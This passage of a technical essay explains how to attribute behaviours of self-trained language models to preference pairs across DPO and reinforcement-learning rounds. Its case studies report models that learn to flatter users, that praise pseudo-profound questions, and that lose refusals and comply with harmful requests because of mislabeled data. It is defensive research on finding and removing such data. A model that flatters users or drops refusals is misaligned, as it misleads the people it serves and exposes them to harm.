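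The optimization effect is the part that existing methods handle best. A gradient step changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta\nabla\ell(\theta)$, where $\eta$ is the step size, so a small shift in $\theta$ comes out of the step multiplied by $I - \eta H$, where $H$ is the Hessian of that batch's loss. If training used example $z$ at step $s$ and ended at step $T$, the effect of removing it on a behaviour $f$ is approximately

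$$f(\theta'_T) - f(\theta_T) \approx \eta_s\, \nabla f(\theta_T)^\top \left[\prod_{k=s+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_k H_k)\right] \nabla \ell(\theta_s, z)$$

Wang and colleagues use this formula, which comes from the earlier work on SGD-influence. The product in the middle describes how later training affects an early change. In a direction where $\eta H$ is 0.01 at every step, about 5 per cent of the change remains after 300 further steps. The whole change remains where the loss is flat, and it grows where the loss curves downwards.

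Later examples that resemble an early one tend to shrink its influence. Wang and colleagues give the example of a document about quantum computing, which matters less to the final model if later batches contain more documents on the subject. This is reasonable for their purposes because the later documents would have been there anyway. In a self-generated dataset, however, the early example may be the reason the later ones exist. A flattering pair in round one can lead to a hundred flattering pairs in round two. A frozen-data calculation then attributes influence to those hundred pairs and assigns less to the early pair, even though it led to them.

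The sampling effect needs a different calculation, because a response is a piece of text and has no derivative. Its probability does have one. For any quantity $g(y)$ that depends on a response, the score-function identity gives

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[g(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[g(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

If a change in weights makes a response 1 per cent more likely, that response counts for 1 per cent more in the average. When $g$ is the training gradient, the identity gives the effect of a shift in the policy on the average update in the next round.

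Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *SAIL*, apply the same identity to the DPO objective itself. They consider a policy that writes its own responses and supplies a share $\lambda$ of the labels. With $F_\theta = \log \sigma(m)$, which is the DPO loss with its sign reversed, the gradient of the objective has three parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\nabla F_\theta]}_{\text{pairs held fixed}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[F_\theta\, \nabla \log\big(\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\big]}_{\text{responses change}} \;+\; \underbrace{\lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[F_\theta\, \nabla F_\theta\big]}_{\text{labels change}}$$

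Ordinary DPO uses only the part that holds the pairs fixed, and Ding and colleagues point out that most online methods do the same. The other two parts correspond to the sampling and labelling effects. Ding and colleagues differentiate the objective because they want a better training step, whereas attribution requires differentiating the weights that the step produces.

The experiments show that the extra gradient terms are usable but don't show how much they matter. With a model of half a billion parameters, the version in which the policy wrote and labelled some of the data improved the win rate by 11.6 per cent. Changing only the labels improved it by 3.9 per cent. Because the baseline was offline DPO, these gains combine the benefit of new data with that of the extra terms. Training could become unstable when the extra terms had a coefficient above 0.4.

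Favourable curvature, which influence functions need, is also harder to guarantee when the responses depend on the policy. In a log-linear policy, where each response has fixed features and training adjusts only their weights, DPO on fixed pairs reduces to logistic regression, a kind of model for which Koh and Liang's influence estimates closely matched retraining. *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyses the SAIL objective for a log-linear policy that generates its own responses. It could guarantee favourable curvature only within a distance of about $0.174/\beta$ from the starting weights, which is about 1.74 at $\beta = 0.1$.

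Wu and colleagues extend the guarantee to a larger region by adding a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. They mention that this could be the previous round's policy, but their proof treats it as fixed, so it doesn't cover cases where an earlier change alters the reference policy.

That reaction is the reference effect. Suppose the Canberra pair comes up again in round two and the original reference model is still in use. A model that trained on the pair in round one starts with a margin of 1, so the pair has a weight of 0.027. The altered model, which never saw the pair, starts with a margin of 0 and a weight of 0.05, so it gets almost twice the push towards Canberra. Training therefore helps it catch up. If each model instead becomes its own reference, both start round two with a margin of 0 and get the same push, so training doesn't narrow the gap between them at the start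 of the round.

*TPMM-DPO* provides some evidence that the choice of reference affects the result. It tested a Llama model with 3 billion parameters over three rounds, with 10 per cent of the labels flipped at random. Ordinary iterative DPO, which uses the previous policy as the reference, peaked in round two and got worse in round three. The paper's alternative uses a weighted blend of all the checkpoints so far as the reference. Its win rate against the initial fine-tuned model was 68.4 per cent when the blend drew on several checkpoints, and 63.0 per cent when the weights could concentrate on one. The comparison doesn't establish that the reference caused the decline in round three, because every round also brought new label errors.

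A reference model can also change in the middle of a round. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) describes either moving the reference slightly towards the current policy at every step or replacing it with the current policy after a set number of steps. Neither method passes a gradient through the update, so the gradients saved during training don't record the reference's dependence on earlier policies.

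Over several rounds the four terms multiply, so a change that crosses two rounds can take any of 16 combinations of routes. For example, it might alter the responses in one round, and training on those responses might then alter the judge in the next. The share of an effect that came through sampling usually can't be cleanly separated from the rest. Liu and colleagues, who derive the optimization and sampling terms for reinforcement learning, describe the two as generally entangled.

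### Selection, missing pairs and chance

The derivatives above describe smooth averages, but the actual loop makes abrupt choices. Suppose the judge scores four responses 4.2, 4.1, 2.5 and 1.0. Lowering the top score by 0.05 leaves the same responses best and worst, so the preference pair doesn't change. Lowering it by 0.15 makes the second response the chosen one, while the rejected response stays the same. *Fast Differentiable Sorting and Ranking* (2020) describes the general problem: ranks are piecewise constant, so their derivatives are "null or undefined". A method that differentiates through the selection will usually get a derivative of zero, and will get none at the points where the selection changes.

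Hu and colleagues conclude that sampling rules out direct gradient-based analysis. That is true of any single set of responses, but averaging over possible sets gets around part of the difficulty. If the model writes $n$ candidates and the judge keeps two, the score-function identity becomes

$$\nabla_s\, \mathbb{E}[g(\text{pair})] = \mathbb{E}\Big[g(\text{pair}) \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_s \log \pi_s(y_i \mid x)\Big]$$

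The sum covers all $n$ candidates, including the discarded ones, because they also affected which two were kept. Dong and colleagues' recipe samples 16 responses per prompt and keeps two in the finished dataset. A developer who saved only the pairs can't compute the estimate. The SAIL formula covers only two responses, which suits Guo and colleagues' method of sampling two at a time but not selecting the best and worst of 16.

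Averaging over responses doesn't smooth out the judge's decisions. Ding and colleagues avoid the problem by making each label probabilistic, with a probability that changes gradually with the weights. Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding judge writes out its verdicts, so if it samples them at random, the chance of a given label also changes gradually. DICE scores responses directly from log-probabilities and pairs the highest with the lowest, so for a given set of responses, a small change in its judge either leaves the pair unchanged or replaces it. *Fast Differentiable Sorting and Ranking* proposes one smooth substitute for ranking, but a derivative computed with any such substitute describes a loop with a different selection rule.

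Even with perfect derivatives, the two runs may have no pairs in common after the deletion. The altered model can answer the same prompt with two new responses, or with two identical ones, in which case some recipes drop the prompt. It then makes no sense to ask how much pair 57 of round two changed. When Yuan and colleagues left out the seed examples of judging, the first DPO round shrank by more than four-fifths, so most of the original pairs had no counterpart. The overall mix of responses to a prompt and the behaviour of the finished models can still be compared.

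The regenerated-data effects of pairs from different rounds overlap. Removing an early flattering pair may prevent many later ones, so its effect includes some of theirs. Adding the effect of one of those later pairs would count part of the same influence twice and overstate how much flattery the data caused.

Chance makes the comparison even harder. Suppose deleting a pair lowers the rate of some trait from 10.0 to 9.9 per cent. In a round of 20,000 independently sampled responses, the observed rate varies by about 0.2 percentage points by chance, and the difference between two runs varies by about 0.3, three times the effect. Averaging around 100 reruns of each version would reduce that noise to a third of the effect. Using the same random seed in both runs helps only a little, because once two responses differ by a word, the rest of their text can diverge. Liu and colleagues had this problem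 with single records, and for their main test they removed 4,096 at a time and averaged over 32 retrainings.

### Do the errors compound?

Hu and colleagues warn that influence scores that ignore the data's dependence on the model would be far from the true effect, "with errors that may compound exponentially over rounds". They argue this but did not measure the errors. Their own method avoids the problem by scoring each record only within the round that used it. They acknowledge that these scores can't be clearly interpreted as showing what would have happened without a record.

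Suppose the weights alone would carry a change forward at its original size, but sampling new data enlarges it by 10 per cent each round. A calculation that leaves out sampling then underestimates the change by a factor of 1.1 after one round, 1.33 after three and 2.6 after ten. This exponential growth depends on sampling adding the same proportion, in the same direction, every round.

Liu and colleagues derive a limit on the error that makes the first of these conditions explicit. If $\rho_t$ is the most that sampling can add in round $t$, relative to what the weights carry, the accumulated relative error is at most

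$$\prod_t (1 + \rho_t) - 1$$

This limit grows exponentially if $\rho_t$ is constant. If the learning rate falls in inverse proportion to the number of rounds since the deletion, the limit grows only as a power of that number. The result is for a reinforcement learning algorithm rather than DPO, and the true error could be much smaller than the limit.

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study models whose predictions change the data they next learn from, and develop a theory of when such changes die out. Their example is a bank that makes risky borrowers more likely to default by charging them more interest. The usual response is to retrain the model, but the retrained model shifts the data again and soon needs retraining itself, as the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains.

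Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data respond weakly enough to the model. In one of their examples, a coin's bias depends partly on a fixed quantity $\mu$ and partly on the model's last prediction, with strength $\varepsilon$. The best new parameter is $\theta_{t+1} = \mu + \varepsilon\theta_t$, so each retraining multiplies an early change by $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, only 2.7 per cent of the change is left after three rounds.

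The coin example resembles restarted DPO, because each new model depends on the last one only through the data. In the example, the frozen-data effect is zero from the first retraining onwards, so a calculation that freezes the data is wrong at first but nearly right later, and its error doesn't compound. But retraining may never settle if any one of the theorem's conditions fails, and neural networks fail one of them because their losses aren't strongly convex.

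A toy model, invented here for illustration, shows growth and decay in the same loop. A trait such as flattery appears in a share $p$ of the model's responses, and the judge prefers responses that have it. A pair can reinforce the trait only if exactly one response has it, which happens with probability $2p(1-p)$ for two random responses. So suppose each round adds $k\,p(1-p)$ to the trait's log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $k$ sets how strongly the pairs reinforce the trait. Nothing else changes the log-odds, so the optimization effect preserves an early change in full.

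Start with $k = 4$ and $p = 0.10$. After three rounds, $p$ has gone from 0.10 to 0.137, 0.204 and 0.329. Now suppose an extra pair had slightly raised the log-odds at the start. The trait would appear a little more often, more pairs would contain the contrast, and the next round would teach the trait more strongly. Differentiating the update shows that each round multiplies a small change in log-odds by

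$$1 + k\,p(1-p)(1-2p)$$

| Round | $p$ at the start | Log-odds added | Multiplier this round | Total, regenerated data | Total, frozen data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.36 | 1.29 | 1.29 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.137 | 0.47 | 1.34 | 1.73 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.204 | 0.65 | 1.38 | 2.40 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.329 | 0.88 | 1.30 | 3.12 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.542 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 2.86 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.762 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 1.77 | 1 |
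| 7 | 0.868 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 1.18 | 1 |

With frozen data, the change stays the same size because every later round adds what it originally added, but with regenerated data it grows to about 2.4 times that size after three rounds. For example, if the early pair adds 0.1 to the log-odds, $p$ after three rounds is 0.351 with frozen data and 0.384 with regenerated data, compared with 0.329 without the pair.

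The multiplier falls below 1 once $p$ passes 0.5. Most responses then have the trait, so a further increase makes contrasting pairs rarer and the model learns less in the next round. The regenerated-data effect is more than three times as large as the frozen-data effect after round four, but only 18 per cent larger by the end of round seven. Measuring the pair's influence after one of these rounds would therefore be a poor guide to its influence after the other.

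A negative $k$ describes a judge that penalizes the trait, as a sensible judge does with "Sydney". With $k = -4$ and $p = 0.10$, the first multiplier is 0.71. The more often the mistake appears, the more pairs correct it, so the frozen-data effect is too large here.

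## How well can a model's change within one round be traced to that round's pairs?

Deleting the Canberra pair from round one can't change the other pairs in that round, because they already exist when training starts. The frozen-data and regenerated-data effects are therefore the same within a single round, and ordinary attribution methods can estimate how much each pair contributed to the change from one checkpoint to the next. Applying these methods to DPO takes some care, and the results depend heavily on which behaviour a developer traces.

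### Scoring a preference pair

*Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, by Zizhuo Zhang and colleagues, works out the influence function for the DPO loss in full. The behaviour it traces is the DPO loss on a held-out set of validation pairs, which represent what the developer wants the model to learn. Zhang and colleagues also replace the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix, because computing it for a language model is impractical. With $n$ validation pairs, the influence of a training pair $d$ becomes

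$$I(d) = \beta\,\sigma(-m_d)\,\Big\langle \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \beta\,\sigma(-m_i)\,\delta_i,\;\; \delta_d \Big\rangle, \qquad \delta = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$$

Each $\delta$ is the direction in which training on one pair pushes the weights. The sum gives the average push of the validation pairs, in which pairs that the model hasn't yet learned count for more. A positive score means that training on $d$ pushes the weights in broadly the same direction and should lower the validation loss, while a negative score means that it should raise it. (This is the reverse of Koh and Liang's sign convention.)

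Without the Hessian, the score is essentially TracIn at one checkpoint, and it lacks the correction that mattered in Koh and Liang's digit classifier. It is also still slow to compute. Scoring 5,000 pairs for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters took about ten hours on one H100 GPU.

### Why the highest-scoring pairs weren't the best

If the scores were reliable, the highest-scoring pairs should be the best to train on. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 5,000 training pairs, 3,000 validation pairs and 300 test pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored the responses. They trained two small models with DPO for five passes through the training pairs. After each pass they scored every pair, split the pairs into equal thirds by score, and continued training separately on each third.

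The lowest third did harm, as expected, raising the loss on the test pairs and pushing the model's average margin on them below zero. The middle third worked best, with the test loss falling steadily and the margin growing. With the highest third, the test loss fell at first and then rose, even though the average margin kept growing.

Loss and margin normally move in opposite directions, but both increased here because training on these pairs widened a few margins enormously and narrowed many others. For example, three test pairs that each have a margin of 1 have an average loss of 0.313. If training changes the margins to 6, −0.5 and −0.5, the average margin rises to 1.67, but the average loss roughly doubles to 0.65, because the first pair had little loss left to remove and the model now ranks the other two wrongly.

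Zhang and colleagues therefore propose a *truncated influence function*, which keeps only the pairs whose scores fall between a lower and an upper cut-off. They attribute the extreme scores to the validation set, whose labels reflect subjective and sometimes mistaken judgements. When some of those labels are wrong, every training pair's score contains an error, and in their derivation the error is typically larger for pairs with larger gradients. Pairs with large gradients would then tend to rank near the top or bottom partly because of this error.

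Truncation is therefore a rule for choosing training data and is not much help in explaining what a model learned. A pair with an extreme score may well have changed the model a great deal. Someone investigating why a model became sycophantic wants to see that pair, but the truncated function discards it. The middle range also includes pairs the model has already learned, because their small weights $\beta\,\sigma(-m_d)$ bring their scores close to zero.

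Truncation does seem to work for selecting data. Exact scores are slow to compute, so Zhang and colleagues approximate them with two faster measurements. One is the pair's current margin, and the other is the difference between its loss under the current model and under a second model trained on the validation pairs. They keep pairs in the middle range on both. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, this took five minutes instead of ten hours, and the selection overlapped with the exact one by 66 to 77 per cent, depending on the checkpoint.

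Llama 3.1 8B trained on the 64 per cent of pairs that this method selected beat the model from before DPO in 87.1 per cent of comparisons on the AlpacaEval prompts. Training on every pair gave a win rate of 78.4 per cent, and training on only the discarded pairs gave 61.2 per cent. Flipping 40 per cent of the validation labels reduced the win rate for the selected pairs to 80.4 per cent, still slightly higher than for the full dataset.

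### Scores go out of date

Developers often filter preference data with a reward model or a stronger language model, which treats quality as a property of the pair alone. Zhang and colleagues conclude that quality also depends on the model, and that a pair can help one model and harm another. The pairs they selected for different models overlapped only partly, with more overlap between models from the same family. Selecting pairs by GPT-4's scores raised Llama 3.1 8B's win rate on Vicuna-Bench, a set of 80 questions, from 73.8 to 80.3 per cent, but lowered Qwen3-8B's from 62.1 to 52.2 per cent. These results apply to large selections of pairs, since nobody removed the same single pair from two models' training data and compared the effects.

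By round three, the policy is in effect a different model. An invented example shows how a pair's score can change sign between rounds. The model has only two weights. Raising the first makes answers more accurate, and raising the second makes them shorter. The training pair being scored pushes the weights in the direction (3, 1). One validation pair rewards accuracy and pushes in the direction (2, 0), while another rewards longer answers and pushes in the direction (0, −4). In round one, with $\beta = 0.1$ and every margin at zero, the average validation push is (0.05, −0.1) and the training pair's score is +0.0025.

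Now suppose that by round three the model has learned to be accurate, so the margin on the accuracy pair is 3, but it hasn't learned to write longer answers. The average validation push is then about (0.005, −0.1), and the same pair scores −0.0043. The pair still teaches accuracy, but there is little accuracy left to gain, so what remains is its unwanted push towards short answers. (The pair's own margin would probably have grown too. That would shrink the score without changing its sign.)

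Zhang and colleagues' measurements suggest that the link between a pair's margin and its influence can weaken within a few passes through the same data. For the small Llama model, the correlation between the two was 0.67 early in training and 0.06 after the fifth pass.

In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) found that a training example's influence changed sign during training in a network small enough to analyse exactly. The network learns which features belong to which animals and plants, and it learns broad distinctions before fine ones. Training on "dog" helps it with "sparrow" while it is learning to tell animals from plants, but makes it worse at "sparrow" later, when it is learning to tell mammals from birds. Retraining without the dog example showed the same pattern. Removing an example for only a short period had the largest effect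 when its estimated influence peaked.

Their theory also gives a reason to expect such peaks. It treats a model in transition as having probability $p$ of still being in the old stage of learning and $1-p$ of having reached the new one. Part of the influence between two examples is then $p(1-p)$ times the product of the two examples' differences in loss between the stages. This part is largest when $p$ is 0.5, and about a fifth as large when $p$ is 0.05. In language models, influence between certain kinds of token also changed abruptly at known stages of learning, though none of these experiments used DPO.

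A score from round one therefore describes the round-one model. If a loop reuses the same human-labelled pair in round three, as DICE can, a developer has to score the pair again with the round-three checkpoint to learn its effect in that round. Filtering a dataset once and reusing the result in every round could keep pairs that have become harmful and leave out others that have become useful.

### Attribution one round at a time

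Hu and colleagues built their method around this kind of repeated scoring for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that also alternates between collecting data and training on it. They score each record from the current round. A record contains a situation $s$, the action $a$ that the policy took, the reward, and an *advantage estimate* $\hat A$, which is a guess at how much better the action was than the policy's average. For a language model, a record is a prompt and a complete response.

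A fixed validation set makes little sense for a policy that keeps encountering new situations, so Hu and colleagues define two other target functions:

$$f^{\text{action}}(\theta) = \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s), \qquad f^{\text{return}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\big[\hat A(s,a)\, \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big]$$

An investigator who wants to know where a habit came from can use $f^{\text{action}}$, which measures how likely the policy is to take a particular action. $f^{\text{return}}$ measures overall progress, and rises when the policy makes better-than-average actions more likely and worse-than-average ones less likely. The average is over actions that the policy took at the start of the round.

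A record's score is its TracIn sum over this round's training steps alone. Each term is the dot product of the gradient of $f$ and the gradient of $L$, the objective that PPO maximizes. The same method would work for DPO with few changes. The record would become a preference pair, $L$ would become the negative DPO loss, and $f$ could be the log-probability of a flattering reply or the average margin on some set of pairs.

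Hu and colleagues examined the records that most harmed $f^{\text{return}}$ in FrozenLake, a game in which an agent crosses a grid. These records tended to have wrong advantage estimates, and a large share had the wrong sign when checked against true advantages estimated from many simulated attempts. Training on those records therefore rewarded a bad move or punished a good one. The closest equivalent in DPO is a pair with its labels swapped.

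The kind of record that mattered also changed over training. In a driving task, the agent first learned to slow down behind another car from simple records in which slowing down had a positive estimate, or another action had a negative one, regardless of the traffic. In later rounds, the top records came from situations similar to the one being explained. Near the end, most scores were close to zero and the ranking was mostly noise, so a list of top records from a late round may mean very little.

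Their filtering algorithm uses the scores during training:

1. Collect a round of records with the current policy.
2. Score every record for $f^{\text{return}}$, using only the weights from the start of the round to save time.
3. Discard some or all of the records with negative scores.
4. Train on the rest, and use the improved policy to collect the next round.

On six standard control tasks, the algorithm needed 20 to 67 per cent fewer rounds than ordinary PPO to reach the same performance. Discarding a similar share of records at random did worse than discarding nothing. Discarding every record with a negative score was often worse than discarding only some of them, probably because the records' effects are not additive.

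Hu and colleagues also used the algorithm to make a language model with 2.7 billion parameters less toxic. Filtering removed about half of the data, which halved the training time in each round, and the model needed fewer than half as many rounds to surpass ordinary training. Total runtime fell to about a quarter.

These results show that the scores are useful for training, but not that each score is accurate. In a separate and more direct check, the researchers removed the negative-scoring records from a single round, retrained from that round's starting weights and compared the result with training on all the records. Performance usually improved. This experiment tests the effect of removal, but only for the whole group of records at once.

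Scoring a round's pairs against that round's own data can miss errors the pairs share, which matters for self-judged loops. Hu and colleagues argue that errors in individual advantage estimates largely average out, which is reasonable if the errors are independent. But if a judge prefers flattery in nine pairs out of ten, the average gradient points towards flattery. The few pairs that favour a frank answer then get negative scores because their gradients oppose the average, so the filter would remove the pairs that a developer worried about flattery most wants to keep. Avoiding this requires a target function from outside the loop.

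### Tracing lost refusals in OLMo 2

The most direct evidence that attribution can work for DPO comes from a fault that nobody planted. OLMo 2 is a family of open language models whose developers published the DPO data and the checkpoints from before and after that stage. During DPO, the 7-billion-parameter model lost some of its refusals and began to comply with certain harmful requests that it had previously turned down. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* traced this change to its training pairs. (Goodfire is a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.)

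The method compares directions in the model's activations instead of gradients. For each of 150 prompts that showed the change, the researchers ran the old refusal and the new compliant reply through the pre-DPO model, averaged the activations over each reply, and subtracted the refusal's average from the compliant reply's. The mean of these differences is a vector that represents the behaviour. For every training pair, they likewise subtracted the rejected response's average activations from the chosen one's, then ranked the pairs by how closely their vectors aligned with the behaviour vector. In the top-ranked pairs, the chosen response complied with a harmful request and the rejected response refused.

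They tested the ranking by changing the data and repeating DPO from the same starting checkpoint.

| Change to the 378,000 DPO pairs | Reduction in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the chosen and rejected labels on those pairs | 78% |
| Remove every pair with a response from any of four source models | 84% |

Removing the top-ranked pairs didn't noticeably reduce scores for mathematics or instruction-following. Swapping their labels caused a small drop in mathematics. At the start of training, a swapped pair pushes the weights in exactly the opposite direction, so swapping would have twice the effect of removing if effects added up. Its effect was only somewhat larger, though no intervention can reduce a rate by more than 100 per cent. Swapping did help, which supports Goodfire's suspicion that many of these pairs had the wrong labels.

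When the researchers removed 30,000 pairs, the activation-based ranking beat both a gradient-based method and a language-model judge that scored toxicity, but both of the others did better with the smallest number removed. Once the researchers had built the vector for the behaviour, the activation method took about 12 GPU-hours to score the full dataset, compared with 128 for the gradient-based method.

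A preference dataset of this kind can also be examined before training. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) did this for Dolci, a set of about 260,000 pairs used to train the newer OLMo 3. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, which often correspond to recognizable concepts. If a group of features was more active in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones, they predicted that DPO would make it more active in the model's own responses.

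When Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci, the predictions accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in what changed across groups of features, and 58 per cent for changes specific to one kind of prompt. They think the second figure was lower because some kinds of prompt made up only about 0.1 per cent of the data. They measured the changes on prompts from the same dataset, which probably makes prediction easier than it would be for prompts from real users.

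Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a summary of the same research, reports that overall sycophancy hardly changed after DPO, but the model started to praise users who asked pseudo-profound questions about physics. This change would be easy to miss. If an attribution method had used overall sycophancy as its target function, there would have been almost no change to trace. The researchers found the pairs that seemed responsible, but changing the data or the training process only partly removed the behaviour. Changes aimed at another fault, invented web links in answers about sensitive topics, also only partly worked.

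Ai2 (2026), the institute that develops the OLMo models, notes that this work depended on access to the individual chosen and rejected responses and to intermediate checkpoints. A developer who runs DPO in rounds needs the same records for every round. A developer who saved only the final model and the latest pairs could not repeat the comparison for round one.

### When removal does no better than chance

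In 2026, researchers had far less success with much the same approach on OLMo 3's supervised fine-tuning, an earlier stage of training in which a model learns to imitate example responses. They trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on about 25,000 examples and chose behaviours that seemed to appear during training, such as presenting both sides of an issue or telling upset users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples for each behaviour with several attribution methods, including influence functions and activation-based scores like Goodfire's. Removing the top-ranked 10 or 25 per cent and retraining rarely reduced a behaviour more than removing the same number of examples at random.

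The methods could find bad data when it was there to find. In a control experiment, the researchers mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, which made the model give misaligned answers 18.7 per cent of the time. Removing the 6,000 examples that a language-model judge ranked highest brought this down to zero, while random removal brought it down to 13.9 per cent. (Influence functions did only a little better than random, at 12.2 per cent.)

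More likely, no small group of examples had taught these behaviours. Training on coding problems alone also produced many of them. OLMo 3 had already seen a lot of assistant-like text before fine-tuning, so perhaps almost any examples of an assistant at work were enough to bring out an assistant's habits. Each example's leave-one-out effect would then be close to zero, as with the duplicated Canberra pair, and even a perfect attribution method would find no example whose removal mattered. The experiment used only 1 per cent of the fine-tuning data, so it doesn't show whether the same is true of the full training run.

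Refusal was the main exception, because removing the examples ranked highest for it did reduce it. The OLMo 2 study was also about refusals, which makes the two OLMo results easier to reconcile. How well a behaviour can be traced may depend more on whether it comes from a recognizable group of examples than on whether the training method is DPO or supervised fine-tuning.

The effects of DPO can also come from many pairs, each contributing a little. *Where do LLM values come from* measured how strongly OLMo 3's responses expressed each of 265 values, and found that DPO made the model put less weight on values related to safety. The average difference in activations between chosen and rejected responses roughly predicted which values the model would express more strongly. A random 1 per cent of the pairs gave similar predictions to the whole dataset, so it is unlikely that a handful of pairs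 caused the changes.

The same work points out that some pair always ranks first, whatever the behaviour and however little that pair contributed, and some pair always ranks last. In one case, where OLMo 3 had learned to go along with a user's apparent delusions, the top pair favoured complying and the bottom pair favoured refusing. The scores didn't explain why the first kind of pair outweighed the second. Comparing the total influence of each kind would help, but the only sure way to find out is to remove a group of pairs and retrain.

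### Why those pairs existed

All of these methods start from a finished list of pairs and ask what each one did to the model. They don't ask how the pairs got onto the list. In the OLMo 2 study, the most effective intervention was the one that came closest to that question. A pool of 20 language models had written the responses, GPT-4o had graded them, and the best became the chosen response, with the rejected one drawn at random from the rest. Dropping four of the 20 models did more than removing 30,000 individually ranked pairs. (It matters how one picks the four, since every ranking method that the researchers tried pointed to a different set.)

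For the OLMo datasets, an investigation can stop there, because training didn't change the models that wrote the responses. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the sources of its pairs, which include a GPT-based judge and synthetic conversations, as well as steps to stop the data from favouring long responses. People chose these sources and steps and can change them.

In a self-generated loop, the round-two policy writes the round-three responses. A developer can't drop that policy from the pool because it is the model being trained. Scoring the round-three pairs might show that 500 of them taught the model to flatter, but not why the policy wrote so much flattery or why the judge preferred it. The cause could be a round-one pair, but its round-three score would be zero if round three didn't reuse it.

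## Can an example's influence be carried forward across rounds?

An estimate of how an early preference pair affected the final model has to start with the change the pair made to the weights in round one and follow that change through all later training. RL-IF, a method by Liu and colleagues, does this for PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that Hu and colleagues studied one round at a time. It can include both the optimization effect and the sampling effect.

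### What RL-IF estimates

Suppose training runs for $T$ rounds. In each round the policy collects a batch of records, and training then takes $M$ gradient steps on them, using $b$ records at a time. Liu and colleagues imagine leaving one record $z$ out of one of these steps. Training then carries on as before, except that the altered policy collects its own records in every later round. If the original run ends with weights $\theta_T$ and the altered run with $\tilde\theta_T$, the effect on a behaviour $f$ is

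$$\text{RL-LOO}(z) = f(\tilde\theta_T) - f(\theta_T)$$

The name is short for "reinforcement learning leave-one-out". This quantity is the regenerated-data effect of using a record once. PPO usually makes several passes through a round's data, so each record has one value per use.

Liu and colleagues set $f$ to a proxy for the final policy's reward with its sign reversed, so a negative score marks a record whose removal would help. They prove that this score equals the expected reward lost by removing the record if changes are small and the advantage estimates are exact. Someone tracing flattery could instead use the log-probability of a flattering reply as $f$.

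A record's measured effect can change from harmful to helpful when it is tracked over several rounds. In LunarLander, a game in which an agent has to land a spacecraft, Liu and colleagues removed individual records and measured the effect after different numbers of rounds. Two of their example records looked harmful within their own round but improved the policy in the long run. A filter that scores one round at a time would probably have discarded them. Single-round scores also had a more systematic error in the other direction, as they tended to overvalue records from late in an episode.

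### Passing the change forward

Computing RL-LOO by retraining would take a new run for every record, so RL-IF estimates it from the original run. Let $\Delta$ be the altered weights minus the original ones. Just after the altered step, $\Delta = \frac{\eta}{b}\nabla\ell(z)$, where $\eta$ is the step size, because that step lacked the record's share of the gradient. The rest of the round's data already exist, so, as in training on fixed data, each remaining step in the round multiplies $\Delta$ by $A = I - \eta H$, where $H$ is that step's Hessian.

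From the next round onwards, the data respond too. Within any one of these rounds, write $d_0$ for the difference at the start and $d_j$ for the difference after step $j$. Then

$$d_j = A_j\,d_{j-1} + B_j\,d_0$$

The matrix $A$ represents the optimization effect and $B$ represents the sampling effect. $B$ multiplies the difference at the start of the round, however many steps have passed since, because the starting policy collected all of that round's data.

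Suppose a model has just one weight, which differs by 0.1 when a round begins, and every step has $A = 0.95$ and $B = 0.05$. After the first step the difference is $0.95 \times 0.1 + 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.1$. It stays at 0.1 after every later step, because training reduces it by 0.005 and the change in the data adds 0.005 back. Without $B$, the difference would fall to 0.074 after six steps.

$B$ is the derivative of the average training step with respect to the weights that generated the data. Measuring it directly would mean generating new data from many slightly different policies. The score-function identity avoids this by using the log-probability gradients of records that the original policy already collected:

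$$B = -\frac{\eta}{b}\sum_{x} \nabla\ell(x)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\theta_t}(x)^{\top}$$

Each record $x$ contributes the push that it gives the weights, multiplied by how sensitive its own probability is to the weights.

An invented example shows why this works. The policy's only weight is the log-odds of flattery, and it flatters in one reply out of ten. A flattering reply pushes that weight up by 1 and a frank reply leaves it unchanged, so ten typical replies give an average push of 0.1. The gradient of a flattering reply's log-probability is $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$. Multiplying each push by the matching gradient and averaging over the ten replies gives 0.09. If an early pair had raised the log-odds by 0.1, the formula predicts that the average push would rise by 0.009, to 0.109. This matches the true flattery rate, which would rise from 10 to 10.9 per cent, and the calculation requires no new replies.

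Liu and colleagues simplify the log-probability gradient by counting only the policy's choice of action and leaving out how a changed policy also ends up in different situations. This simplification would introduce no error for a language model with a fixed set of prompts if each record is a prompt and a complete response, since changing the weights doesn't change which prompts the model receives.

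For a model with a billion weights, $A$ and $B$ would each have $10^{18}$ entries, but the method never computes them in full. Multiplying a vector by $A$ takes one extra derivative calculation, and multiplying by $B$ takes only dot products. The method starts with the gradient of $f$ at the final weights and carries that vector backwards through training. At each step, the dot product of the vector with a record's scaled gradient gives the record's score, so one backward pass scores every use of every record.

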